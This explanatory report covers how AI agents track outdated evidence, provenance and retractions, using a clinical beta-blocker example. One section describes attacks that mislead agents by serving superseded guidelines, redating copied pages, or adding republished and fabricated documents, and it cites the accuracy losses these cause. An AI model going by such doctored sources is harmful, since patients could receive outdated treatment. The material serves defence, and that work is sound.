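|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label removed | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Falsely dated as newer | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A falsely recent date misled the two larger models most. Reliance on the note jumped when its date was one day later than the current value's, and a bigger gap made little further difference. In the most misleading version of a separate test, the 8B model followed the outdated note every time, while the 0.6B model followed it 63% of the time.

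This is probably because larger models read dates more accurately, as a separate check found. Preferring the newer of two values is usually sensible, so the models were partly reasoning well from a false date. But they gave too little weight to the prompt's label, which marked the calendar's value as current.

The pattern was similar but less regular in three Llama models, where the false date added 6 points at 1B, 53 at 3B and 41 at 8B. Hu and Ramachandran tested nothing larger than 8B, so the trend may not continue in the much larger models that power most current agents.

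They also compared three ways of presenting the conflict. The figures are the share of correct choices.

| What the model saw | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values, unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Both values, each with its source and date | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| Only the current value | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Labels and metadata (here, the source and date) are easy to add and helped every model, though the smaller ones still made many mistakes. Marking the current value as authoritative also helped the two larger models but hardly affected the others. A written instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made results worse.

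It worked best to have software resolve the conflict before the model saw it, since the model then had no outdated value to choose. The remaining difficulty is getting the software to identify the outdated value correctly.

### Overwrite the old note or keep it?

Once the software identifies an outdated note, it can either replace the note with the new one or keep it and mark it invalid. Replacing it is simple and often works. On a test of plain factual updates, *TEPA* (2026) reports a score of 89% for memory systems that replaced the old value and 58% for one that kept adding notes.

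Murshed compared overwriting old notes with marking them invalid. With reliable matching, both put the current note first for 97% of questions. Marking notes invalid took about twice the storage (995 notes instead of 467) but kept every old note available. With the weaker method of matching notes by similar wording, overwriting did slightly better, at 86% against 82%, because wrongly invalidated notes ranked below the notes that had displaced them.

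An agent that keeps its old notes can undo a mistaken update. If it overwrites one patient's dose with another's, the correct dose is lost, but if it only marks the correct dose as invalid, it can remove the mark later. Keeping old notes also helps because two notes that seem to conflict may turn out to apply under different conditions (*MEMOIR*, 2026). For example, "continue" and "consider stopping" are both correct advice on beta-blockers, for patients with different ejection fractions.

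Merging notes aggressively can also lose details that nobody meant to remove. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes an early version of its system that merged similar notes to save space. That version answered questions about unchanged facts less well than plain retrieval did. The later version kept distinct facts and retired a fact only when a newer one contradicted it.

Both approaches fail if the software treats the last note to arrive as the newest. A hospital letter about a January visit may reach the clinic after the June appointment at which the patient stopped metoprolol. When Murshed made a quarter of the facts arrive out of order, the score for overwriting by order of arrival fell from 97% to 73%. Comparing dates before overwriting kept the score at 97%, provided the dates were correct.

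Keeping old notes can still cause errors if the model sees them. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), 72 of 81 answers were correct when the memory showed each version as a separate dated entry, compared with 79 when a single prose passage described the history. The system in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) keeps replaced notes for later inspection but doesn't show them to the model that answers.

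For the clinic, it is best to keep the note "takes metoprolol", record that it stopped applying in June, and leave it out of ordinary searches. The agent then won't renew the drug by mistake, and a doctor who asks what the patient was taking in March can still find out.

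## What should an agent record about each piece of evidence?

For its note about metoprolol, the clinic's agent mainly needs to record when the fact stopped being true. For the guideline it acted on, it needs to record more, including the publisher, the edition, the literature search behind the recommendation and any later version that replaced it. An agent that saves only the recommendation's wording loses these details.

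The table lists nine fields worth recording. The middle column shows example values for the old beta-blocker advice, assuming that the clinic is in England, its guideline dates from 2015 and the request arrives on 1 December 2026.

| Field | Entry for the beta-blocker advice | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | After a heart attack, patients with an ejection fraction of 50% or above should take a beta-blocker for life | Applying the advice to the wrong patients |
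| Source and version | Heart attack guideline, 2015 edition, section on long-term medicines | Citing the right guideline but the wrong edition |
| Last search date | Not stated | Mistaking the publication date for the date of the evidence |
| Validity period | From 2015; in doubt since 2024, when a large modern trial found no benefit | Using the advice outside the period when it applied |
| Replacing document | NICE's current guideline: consider 12 months, then discuss stopping or continuing | Following the old text when a newer one exists |
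| Retraction status | No notice found for the guideline or its main trials on 1 December 2026 | Relying on withdrawn findings |
| Time retrieved | 1 December 2026 | Being unable to tell later which text the agent saw |
| Time last checked | 1 December 2026; no earlier check on record | Mistaking a recent download for a recent check |
| Conclusions that rest on it | This patient's renewal; the clinic's repeat-prescription template | Correcting the advice but not the decisions based on it |

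The first field takes the most judgement. The guideline's sentence covered every survivor, but the evidence now differs by ejection fraction, so the agent needs separate records for patients below 40%, at 40–49%, and at 50% or above. It should also keep the original sentence, because dividing it is an interpretation and could be wrong.

"Not stated" is a useful entry because a later reader who found the search date blank couldn't tell whether the guideline omitted the date or nobody had looked for it. "No notice found" is useful for the same reason, which is why that entry has a date. A model may also misread a blank, as the citation checkers misread their incomplete record of replaced standards.

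### When a fact held and when the system learned it

Database designers distinguish two kinds of time. Valid time is the period when a fact was true in the world. Transaction time is the period when the database listed it as true. A database that stores both is called bitemporal.

Suppose a patient started metoprolol on 10 January 2025 and a hospital doctor stopped it on 14 March 2026, but the hospital's letter didn't reach the clinic until 2 June. A bitemporal database keeps the old entry, marks it as replaced, and adds a corrected one:

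| Fact | True from | True until | Entered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes metoprolol | 10 January 2025 | No end known | 10 January 2025 | 2 June 2026 |
| Takes metoprolol | 10 January 2025 | 14 March 2026 | 2 June 2026 | Still current |

The clinic can now tell both that the patient was not taking metoprolol on 1 May and that its records on that day showed they were. If the agent renewed the prescription that day, the renewal was a mistake caused by a late letter. Someone investigating it would need to know the cause, because a better model would have made the same mistake.

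Valid time is harder to fill in for medical evidence, because nobody can say exactly when the old beta-blocker advice stopped being right. The agent should record when the contrary evidence appeared, label that date as such, and mark the true end date as unknown.

Valid time and transaction time also let the agent record a retraction differently from a replacement. The agent gives a replaced rule an end date, but it records no valid period for a retracted paper's finding if the data were fabricated. It keeps the finding's transaction times so that it can identify the decisions it made while it still trusted the paper.

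### Where a claim came from

Dates don't explain how a sentence ended up in the agent's store. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model for recording this. It describes entities (such as a document, dataset or note), the activities that use and produce them, and the people, organisations or software responsible.

For the beta-blocker advice, the chain starts with trials from the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers pooled those trials, and a guideline panel used the pooled result to write a recommendation. The clinic's agent summarised the recommendation in a note, which it then used to renew a prescription. In PROV, each document or note is an entity, each step is an activity, and each activity can have a named party responsible for it.

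PROV has separate terms for revisions, quotations and other kinds of derivation, which helps when an agent writes its own notes. Anyone can check a quotation word for word against the original, but a model's summary may have dropped a condition such as the ejection fraction.

A chain of this kind can also show that two sources rest on the same evidence. If a textbook and a hospital protocol both recommend lifelong beta-blockers, an agent might count them as independent support, although both rely on the same pooled analysis from the 1990s. *Distance from the Truth* (Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the checks that payment firms run on merchants, where two suppliers repeating the same error should not count as two confirmations. It is a white paper from a company that sells identity checks, and it proposes a design without testing it, but the reasoning applies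 equally to guidelines.

PROV has a term for recording that an entity, such as a claim, has expired, but somebody has to discover this and enter it.

### Retracted papers

Chatbots have often used retracted papers without mentioning the retraction. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed papers, 30 times each. Journals had retracted the papers, or the papers had raised other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. The researchers also asked ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true, and about two thirds of the answers were positive.

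GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so newer models may do better. But research tools that search the literature have had the same problem. For *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), *MIT Technology Review* asked four such tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of them noted a retraction. Consensus then added better retraction data to its search engine, and in a later test it cited five of the papers. The test was small and the products have since changed, but the results suggest that much of the problem was missing data, which is easier to fix than a model's judgement.

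The data go missing because a retraction changes the journal's own page but not other copies. In *The persistence of error*, Davis (2012) searched outside the publishers' websites for copies of 1,779 retracted papers and found 321 public copies, only 15 of which carried a retraction statement. Three quarters of the papers were also in the personal libraries of people who used Mendeley, a reference manager.

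An agent's document store may hold a PDF that someone downloaded before the paper was retracted, or an early version posted under a different identifier. Retrieval software also splits papers into passages, so a passage from the results section may not include the "retracted" notice printed across the first page.

The agent should store each paper's permanent identifier and those of its other versions, and look them up in a list of retractions just before it relies on the paper. Crossref, the organisation that registers most of these identifiers, has made the Retraction Watch database free to use since 2023. If the evidence is a guideline, the agent should ideally also look up the main trials behind it, because the panel may have relied on a paper that a journal later retracted.

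### How a change spreads to other conclusions

An agent that finds a retracted paper or a replaced guideline also needs to check whether it has already used that source. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a "truth maintenance system" for this kind of problem, which stored each conclusion with the reasons for it and withdrew the conclusion when a reason no longer held.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this idea to the notes of agents that run on language models. Their system links notes in two ways: one note can support another, and a decision can use a note. When new evidence arrives, the system works through four steps:

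1. A language model compares the evidence with the stored notes and labels each relation, for example as a duplicate, an update, a contradiction or unrelated.
2. Fixed rules check the labels. A note that the evidence directly replaces becomes "superseded".
3. The software follows the links outward from that note. Notes that it supported become "needs verification", and decisions that used those notes become "historical only". If two paths lead to the same note, the note gets the more serious label.
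4. When a question comes in, the software ranks notes partly by these labels and checks whether the question assumes something that is no longer true.

Notes that the software doesn't reach stay "active", and it never deletes the original text. In the beta-blocker case, the labels might look like this:

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Supports current decisions | Advice for patients with an ejection fraction of 35% |
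| Needs verification | Rests on something that changed | The clinic's repeat-prescription template |
| Historical only | Answers questions about the past | Last year's decision to renew metoprolol |
| Superseded | Newer evidence replaced it | Lifelong treatment for patients at 50% or above |

The third row shows a weakness in the scheme. Last year's renewal is a past decision, but the patient is still taking the tablets. If the agent files the renewal as history, nobody may think to review it. An agent that acts in the world should mark a decision with continuing effects as "needs verification" and tell somebody.

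Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 constructed cases, each with six notes, one new piece of evidence and three questions. PACMI got 3 of the 300 answers wrong. The best alternative, which links related notes but doesn't label whether they are valid, got 29 wrong. The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact, where PACMI scored 97% and the alternative 71%.

Following the links may have contributed little to that result. When the researchers switched off the third step, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). When they switched off the check for outdated assumptions, errors on those questions rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. The likely reason for the smaller effect is that each case was tiny. The model was given five entries at a time, and these almost always included the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences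 without the links. Links should matter more in a store with thousands of notes, but the researchers didn't test one.

The larger limit is that PACMI doesn't work out the links from the text, so people had to enter them by hand for every case. Every case also had the same chain of three notes, and each linked note was affected. The test therefore couldn't show whether the system withdraws too much, which is the main danger with the beta-blocker advice. A note about a patient at 35% may link to the same guideline and need no change.

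An agent can record many of the links between its conclusions and its sources as it works, by saving which sources it used each time it reaches a conclusion. This is much easier than reconstructing the links later. The saved list may still be wrong, because the model may not have relied on everything it retrieved, and may have relied on something it learned in training that isn't on the list.

### Keeping the strength of evidence apart from its freshness

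The nine fields don't include how good the evidence is. An agent shouldn't combine quality and age in one confidence score, because they call for different responses. The old beta-blocker advice rested on randomised trials but is out of date for some patients. A recommendation that a committee agreed last month without any trials is recent but weak. Checking for newer evidence would help with the beta-blocker advice but probably not with the committee's recommendation.

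Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026), in *EA-Graph*, keep the two apart in a memory system for agents that write software. Each claim has an evidence grade (proven, partial or unknown) and a separate freshness label (fresh or stale). Two rules determine what the agent may do with an answer that depends on several claims:

- The answer gets the lowest evidence grade of any claim behind it. One partial claim among four proven ones makes the answer partial.
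- If any claim behind the answer is stale, the system refuses to give the answer and names the source that needs checking, however strong the evidence was.

A third rule prevents language models from verifying their own proposals. Anything a model proposes is first labeled "partial" and becomes "proven" only after ordinary software or a direct observation confirms it.

"Proven" here describes how the agent established the claim, not how strong the medical research behind it is. A medical agent would need to record both, because it might have accurately copied a recommendation from a guideline that had little evidence for it.

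To detect changes, EA-Graph stores a hash, a short code computed from the exact content the agent checked. If the content changes, so does the hash. This precision avoids many false alarms. In the test programs, an update affected about 17 of 96 functions, but a system that tracked whole files would have flagged about 88. An agent that tracked whole guidelines instead of single recommendations would raise similar false alarms.

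The system also marks a claim "unprovable" if its source has changed and the agent can't get the new version. The agent has to report this instead of guessing. It also keeps the last version that worked, since losing the proof that something is right doesn't make it wrong. Similarly, if an agent in a clinic can no longer support a prescription, it should raise the question with a doctor, and the patient should keep taking the drug in the meantime.

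Hsu and colleagues tested a reduced version in seven generated programs. The agent received an updated reference with some values changed and some content missing, and had to sort its earlier claims into unaffected, affected and unprovable. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, did better in all seven with EA-Graph's records than with ordinary written notes or no notes. The written notes covered the same 96 functions and were all correct, so the advantage came from storing what each claim had been checked against. The larger Claude Sonnet 5 scored perfectly with EA-Graph's records but often did so without them, so the test couldn't show a benefit for that model. The partial and unknown grades and the rule for combining grades are a sensible design, but the researchers didn't test them.

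Hashes would work less well in medicine. When a new trial appears, the old guideline's text stays the same, so its hash would still match and the agent would see no reason to check. An edit that leaves the advice unchanged could also cause a needless refusal. NICE's December 2024 change to its heart attack guideline only added links, but it could have altered the hash of a passage. An agent can use hashes to notice edits, but it also needs the regular searches and triggers that living reviews use.

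Failing to record that a conclusion depends on a source is more dangerous than a needless refusal, because if the source changes, the agent gets no warning and the conclusion looks as sound as any other. Hsu and colleagues suggest building the list of dependencies in two independent ways and comparing the results. For example, a clinic could compare the sources its agent logged with those cited in the agent's written explanation, and have someone review the differences.

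### The US rule on source information

An agent can record some of these fields itself, such as the time of retrieval, but others must come from whoever made the source. US regulators have required some of this information in health software for years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) summarises an older ONC standard that required the software to let users see the citation, developer, funding source and release or revision information behind its clinical advice.

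ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out the current standard, which has separate lists of source information for two kinds of tool. Evidence-based tools apply rules from research or guidelines, for example to issue a reminder to prescribe a drug. Predictive tools use data to estimate something, such as a patient's risk of sepsis. Since January 2025, developers who supply predictive tools have had to disclose 31 items, including the training data, how well the tool performs and how they will maintain it.

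ONC is now removing much of this. Its proposal, summarised in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have dropped 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and the disclosures for AI tools, often called model cards. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, the final rule removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, but it still ends the model cards and the related duty to manage risks. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the US government's audit office, confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December, so the old requirements formally still apply in early December.

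The effect on revision dates for evidence-based tools is less clear. Pennic describes the change as applying to predictive tools, but cites the part of the regulation that contains the lists for both kinds. A hospital that relies on those dates should check the amended text before the end of December.

One of ONC's reasons for the removal was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC also argued that the paperwork discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. The low-readership argument is even weaker for AI agents, which can read every field each time they use a tool.

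Even the full requirement would have filled only part of the evidence record. A revision date shows when someone last changed a tool or its reference, which may be years after the last literature search. The rule covers tools supplied with certified software, but the clinic's agent found its beta-blocker advice in an ordinary document. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to request them again with every model update. A clinic that buys an agent could also use its purchase contract to request the date of the last literature search behind each recommendation the agent relies on, and any document that has replaced that recommendation.

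## Can the dates and records themselves be trusted?

Records like these help only if they are accurate, and some people have reasons to falsify them. Someone can mislead an agent without writing a false document, by passing off an old one as current or putting a new date on weak text. An old guideline is especially useful for this because its publisher, wording and references are all genuine.

Suppose the clinic's agent reads its heart attack guideline from a copy on another website. Whoever runs that site could keep serving the 2015 edition after the publisher has replaced it, or change "2015" to "2026" at the top of the page. Either way, the agent might renew the beta-blocker as a matter of routine, and its log would list a reputable source.

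Website owners already have a commercial reason to change dates, because search engines often favour pages that look recently updated. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that most page updates are minor edits that still reset the "last updated" date. A broken download or a cataloguing error can also leave an agent with an old text or a wrong date, so checks against attacks are useful even if nobody is attacking.

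### Do models prefer text with a newer date?

Many search systems use a language model to reorder the results before the agent reads them. To test whether dates influence this step, Fang and colleagues took the top 100 passages retrieved for each of 129 questions and had seven models rank them by relevance. They then added an invented publication date to every passage. The passage that a model had ranked last got 1 January 2025, the one above it got 2024, and so on up to 1926 for the top passage. The models ranked the passages again with these dates attached.

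The average date of the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of questions. This shift is modest, since reversing the whole list would have made the top ten 90 years newer. But some passages moved far, one of them by 95 places.

Four of the models also chose between pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. When the researchers dated each model's preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, the models switched their choice in 9–25% of pairs on average.

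These figures probably overstate the preference for newer text. The passages that a model had ranked highest always got the oldest dates, so any change in its ranking looked like a preference for newer text, even if the added words had only shuffled the order. Giving every passage the same date would have shown how much the rankings changed when no passage appeared newer. The models tested were also from 2023 and 2024.

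When the date does matter, ranking models often give it too little weight. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 of them on 7,316 questions about current facts, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one correct passage and 50 wrong ones, all with timestamps. Of the wrong passages that a model ranked above the correct one, 84–98% were outdated, and the rest were current but didn't contain the answer. The share depends on how many of the 50 were outdated to begin with, but the models didn't just pick the newest text.

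The two studies are compatible. Dates can affect a ranking even when they are irrelevant, but the effect can be too small to outweigh an old passage's close match to the question.

Rewarding recency creates a different weakness, because random or wrong dates can then distort the ranking. An and colleagues scored ranking methods from 0 to 100 by how near the top they placed the right passages. On questions about current facts, a method that adds a recency score got 78, against 62 for a standard model. On ordinary questions whose passages had random dates, it got 40, against 61. A carefully worded instruction to the standard model worked better than the recency score, with 79 on the first set and 59 on the second. The re-ranker that Ahmed and colleagues built also failed when its dates were wrong, so a developer who rewards recency needs to know where the dates come from.

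### How a changed date can change the answer

Even the date on which software fetched a page can affect a model's answer. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave five open models two versions of the same Wikipedia page. Each version had its true revision date and an assigned "collection date", supposedly when software had fetched it. In one example, the models had to say which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The older version named the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one the Boston Bruins.

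The researchers then swapped the two collection dates, which were the day of the question and the day after, and changed nothing else. Across 595 pages, accuracy was 38 to 51 percentage points lower when the older version had the date of the question. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, fell from 77% to 28%. On a separate set of 128 pages, telling the models not to choose by collection date made little difference.

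An agent could run into a similar problem without any attack. It might fetch an old copy of a page from another site today after saving a newer version yesterday. When Oh and colleagues tested this on 497 pages, accuracy was 29 to 40 points lower than when the newer version had the later fetch date.

The effect was much smaller when both collection dates were months after the date in the question. The swap also affected the strongest models much less, lowering the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by at most 2.3 points on the 128 pages. A developer who uses a smaller model could keep the collection date in the agent's log and leave it out of the prompt. Showing the true collection date lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 15.2 points compared with leaving it out, but the difference was statistically clear in only three of the five models.

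*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how models answer 144 questions when given correct documents mixed with deliberately misleading ones. Some of the misleading documents were old claims republished under a new date, and others were fabricated. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

| Documents given to the model | Correct answers |
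|---|---|
| Correct documents only | 70.8% |
| Outdated documents added | 64.6% |
| Outdated documents and near misses added (such as US figures for a worldwide question) | 55.6% |
| Republished and fabricated documents added as well | 43.1% |
| Same documents, with their web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The fourth row combines republished and fabricated documents, so it can't show how much harm the new dates did by themselves. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of dates separately by swapping them between correct and outdated documents, which lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping web addresses between correct and deceptive documents lowered accuracy by 23.6 points.

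The models therefore relied heavily on where a document appeared to come from. That is sensible if the address is genuine, but even a reputable site can host an old guideline.

### How software updates guard against old versions

Software developers faced this problem long before AI agents did. A program that updates itself downloads files from servers that an attacker might control. Old versions are useful to attackers because their security flaws are often public. Publishers digitally sign each file to show who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but an old version has a valid signature too.

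The Update Framework is a published design for secure updates. Work on it began in 2009, building on research that had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. It describes two attacks that use old files:

- **Rollback:** the attacker gets a computer to install an older version than one it already knew was available.
- **Indefinite freeze:** the attacker keeps sending the same outdated information, so the computer never learns that a newer version exists.

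To prevent both, the publisher signs small files that describe the software, each with a version number and an expiry date. An update works roughly like this:

1. The computer notes the time and downloads a "timestamp" file, which an automated process signs again at frequent intervals.
2. It checks that the signature came from the right publisher.
3. It compares the version number with the last one it accepted. If the new number is lower, it stops and reports a possible rollback.
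4. It checks the expiry date. If the file has expired, it stops and reports a possible freeze.
5. It uses a hash in the timestamp file to confirm that it has the right list of current versions, and through that list it checks the software itself.

Version numbers can't stop a freeze, in which an attacker keeps sending the same file, because the number never goes down. They also can't protect a newly installed program, which has no earlier version to compare against. Expiry dates limit the damage in both cases if the computer's clock is right. An attacker who controls the connection can still block updates, but the computer will detect that its file has expired.

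The blog post *Why does it need to be so TUF?* from Sigstore, a project that helps developers sign software, calls the frequent signing by far the most controversial part of the design and says it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The case for frequent signing is stronger for guidelines, because an agent can easily keep using an old copy for years even without an attacker.

Website certificates have moved towards shorter lifetimes for a related reason. A certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right site. If someone steals the site's secret key, the issuer can revoke the certificate. But browsers often couldn't reliably check whether a certificate had been revoked, and many accepted it anyway. A browser can check an expiry date without contacting anyone. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, the industry group that sets the rules for certificates, voted to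 cut their maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47 days by March 2029.

Retraction notices, like revocations, can fail to reach the agents that need them, since most copies of retracted papers outside the publisher's site don't carry a notice. An agent that must renew its permission to use a source will eventually stop relying on an old copy, even if no notice reaches it.

### What a signature on a guideline would prove

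A guideline body could adopt much of this by signing each recommendation together with its version number and publishing a signed list of current versions that expires after a few days. The clinic's agent would then reject any edition older than one it had already seen. If the list had expired, the agent would record that it didn't know whether the guideline was current. Changing the date on a copied page would have little effect, because the agent would check the version against the signed list.

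However, a software publisher decides which version is the latest, whereas the evidence determines whether medical advice is still right. If an automated process had renewed the signature on the old beta-blocker advice every day, it would have renewed it the day after REDUCE-AMI was published. The signature would have proved that the advice came from the guideline body and that the body hadn't replaced it, but not that the advice still fitted the evidence.

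The signed list should therefore include the date somebody last searched for new evidence, separately from the signature date. If an agent saw only the signature date, it could mistake a daily automatic renewal for a daily review. Signatures also can't settle disagreements between publishers. The European and English guidelines could both have valid signatures and still give different advice on beta-blockers.

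An organisation can apply similar controls to its own documents. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a document store that gives agents the latest approved version by default and logs which version they used. Each version's hash also covers its author, time, version number and the previous version's hash, so software can detect an altered or backdated entry. In the stricter of two settings, somebody other than the author must approve each new version. The default setting approves new documents automatically, so a clinic would need to change it.

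Sulpovar, the lead author, works for PromptOwl, a software company. In a 30-question test with outdated versions in the store, the system answered 97% correctly, compared with 90–93% for keyword search, a difference of only one or two questions. The design doesn't account for a reviewer who approves misinformation, and a reviewer could just as easily approve advice that a new trial has made out of date.

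### Checking records with fixed rules

Software can check a record's origin and age without judging what it says. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* with EvidenceNet, a system for AI agents that configure computer networks. Before EvidenceNet accepts that a job is finished, it collects readings from the routers involved. It records where each reading came from, which command produced it, and a hash of the result. It also keeps a counter that goes up every time an agent changes the network. A reading is stale if the counter has gone up since it was taken.

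The researchers replayed three successful jobs under five conditions, three times each. They compared the fixed checks with a judge that considered only the content of the readings.

| Evidence | Accepted by the content-only judge | Accepted by the fixed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and current | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Replaced with a different record | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
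| Stale, because a fault had since occurred | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Current, and showing the fault | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The content-only judge accepted all 27 wrong-source, substituted or stale records, and the fixed checks rejected all of them. The test design partly guaranteed this result, because the bad records looked satisfactory and the judge ignored their origin and age. The network was working in 18 of the 27 cases, but in the nine stale cases the judge approved a network that had stopped working properly. The test covered only three underlying jobs on small test networks.

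A further test is more informative because the defects were visible in the evidence itself. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, reviewed 24 sets of evidence that each contained one defect, such as an outdated reading or one that a later reading contradicted. Both models accepted all 24 sets all three times they were asked. A program with rules for the four kinds of defect caught all 24, but it would miss any kind it had no rule for. Stronger models might do better, since GPT-5.5 caught nearly all the replaced internet standards when Shah and colleagues showed it the old and new texts together.

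For the clinic, ordinary software should check everything it can compare exactly, including the publisher, version number and expiry date, leaving the model to assess whether the advice fits the patient. These checks still depend on truthful records. Zhang and colleagues point out that a signature can identify who issued a record but can't show that the issuer told the truth.

Even an accurate record can go out of date between the agent's check and its action, and an attacker can exploit that gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) judged this possible in 56 of 66 agent tasks. They based that judgment on the steps each task required, not on actual attacks.

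## How can an agent estimate the chance that a claim is out of date?

A record can show when somebody last checked a claim, but not what has happened since. If the last literature search behind a recommendation was four years ago, the agent has to estimate the chance that newer evidence has made the recommendation out of date. It can start with a figure from the survival studies of reviews and guidelines, then adjust it for the subject, later checks and anything else it knows about the claim.

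### Survival and hazard

Let *T* be the time until a claim goes out of date. The survival function is the chance that the claim is still valid at time *t*:

*S*(*t*) = Pr(*T* > *t*)

If *S*(4) is 0.78, the claim has a 22% chance of being out of date after four years.

The hazard, *h*(*t*), is the rate at which claims that are still valid at time *t* go out of date. Over a short period *dt*:

*h*(*t*) *dt* ≈ Pr(*t* < *T* ≤ *t* + *dt*, given that *T* > *t*)

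Engineers use the same formulas for machines. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.02 a year, which means that about 20 of every 1,000 working hard drives fail in a year. Adding up the hazard from the start to time *t* gives the cumulative hazard *H*(*t*), and *S*(*t*) = exp(−*H*(*t*)), where exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*.

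A falling hazard means that faulty drives fail early, and a rising hazard means that drives wear out. If the hazard is constant, a drive's age doesn't affect its chance of failing next month.

### Testing a constant hazard

The constant-hazard or exponential model is the simplest, because it needs only one number, the yearly rate λ:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*)

Setting *S*(*t*) to one half at the median gives λ = 0.693 ÷ median. The 100 reviews in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* had a median of 5.5 years, so λ is 0.126 per year. The table compares the model's predictions with the share of reviews that had an update signal.

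| Time since publication | Predicted out of date | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 0% | 7% |
| 1 year | 12% | 15% |
| 2 years | 22% | 23% |

The two-year prediction is close, but the model starts at 0%, so it leaves out the 7% of reviews that were already out of date when they appeared. Adding that 7% at the start and refitting the rate doesn't help much, because the predictions for one and two years become 17% and 26%, both slightly too high.

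An agent should measure a review's age from the end of its literature search, since the review can miss any trial published after that. Measured from that date, 4% of the reviews had a signal within one year and 11% within two. About 7% of the reviews without a signal after the first year had one by the end of the second, so the yearly risk seems to have risen at first.

An agent can also adjust the rate for the subject. Cardiovascular reviews reached a signal at 2.70 times the rate of other reviews. Multiplying the average rate of 0.126 a year by 2.70 gives 0.34 a year, or a 49% chance of a signal within two years. The ratio's confidence interval is wide and gives a range of 29% to 74%. The 49% estimate is probably too high, because the average rate already includes the cardiovascular reviews.

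### Do older claims become safer?

The Weibull model lets the hazard change with age by adding a second number, the shape κ:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/τ)^κ)

*h*(*t*) = (κ/τ) × (*t*/τ)^(κ − 1)

Here the time scale τ is the age by which about 63% of claims have gone out of date. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the model is the same as the exponential one. The hazard falls with age if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1.

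For the 113 Spanish recommendations, the hazard fell over time. The last column gives this hazard, which is the share of recommendations still valid at the start of each year that went out of date during that year.

| Year since the search | Valid at start | Valid at end | Lost during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| Second | 92.0% | 85.7% | 6.8% |
| Third | 85.7% | 81.3% | 5.1% |
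| Fourth | 81.3% | 77.8% | 4.3% |

A Weibull curve with a shape of about 0.8 and a τ of about 22 years fits all four points to within a percentage point. A constant hazard that matches the fourth year predicts a loss of only 6.1% in the first year.

However, four points from four guidelines are weak evidence. Only 25 recommendations went out of date, roughly nine in the first year, then seven, five and four. The confidence interval for the first year's loss runs from 3% to 13%, which easily includes the losses of the later years. The τ of 22 years is also extrapolated from only four years of data. The two models give matching results for the fourth year, but the median is 11 years with the constant hazard and 14 with the Weibull curve.

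The hazard can also fall across a group of claims even if no single claim becomes safer. Suppose half of an agent's claims have a 15% chance of going out of date each year and the other half have a 1% chance. In the first year, 8% of the claims go out of date. By the fourth year, many of the fast-changing claims are already out of date, so only 6.4% of the remaining claims go out of date that year, although each is as likely to do so as before. If the agent knows that a claim belongs to the fast-changing group, it should use the 15% rate however long the claim has lasted.

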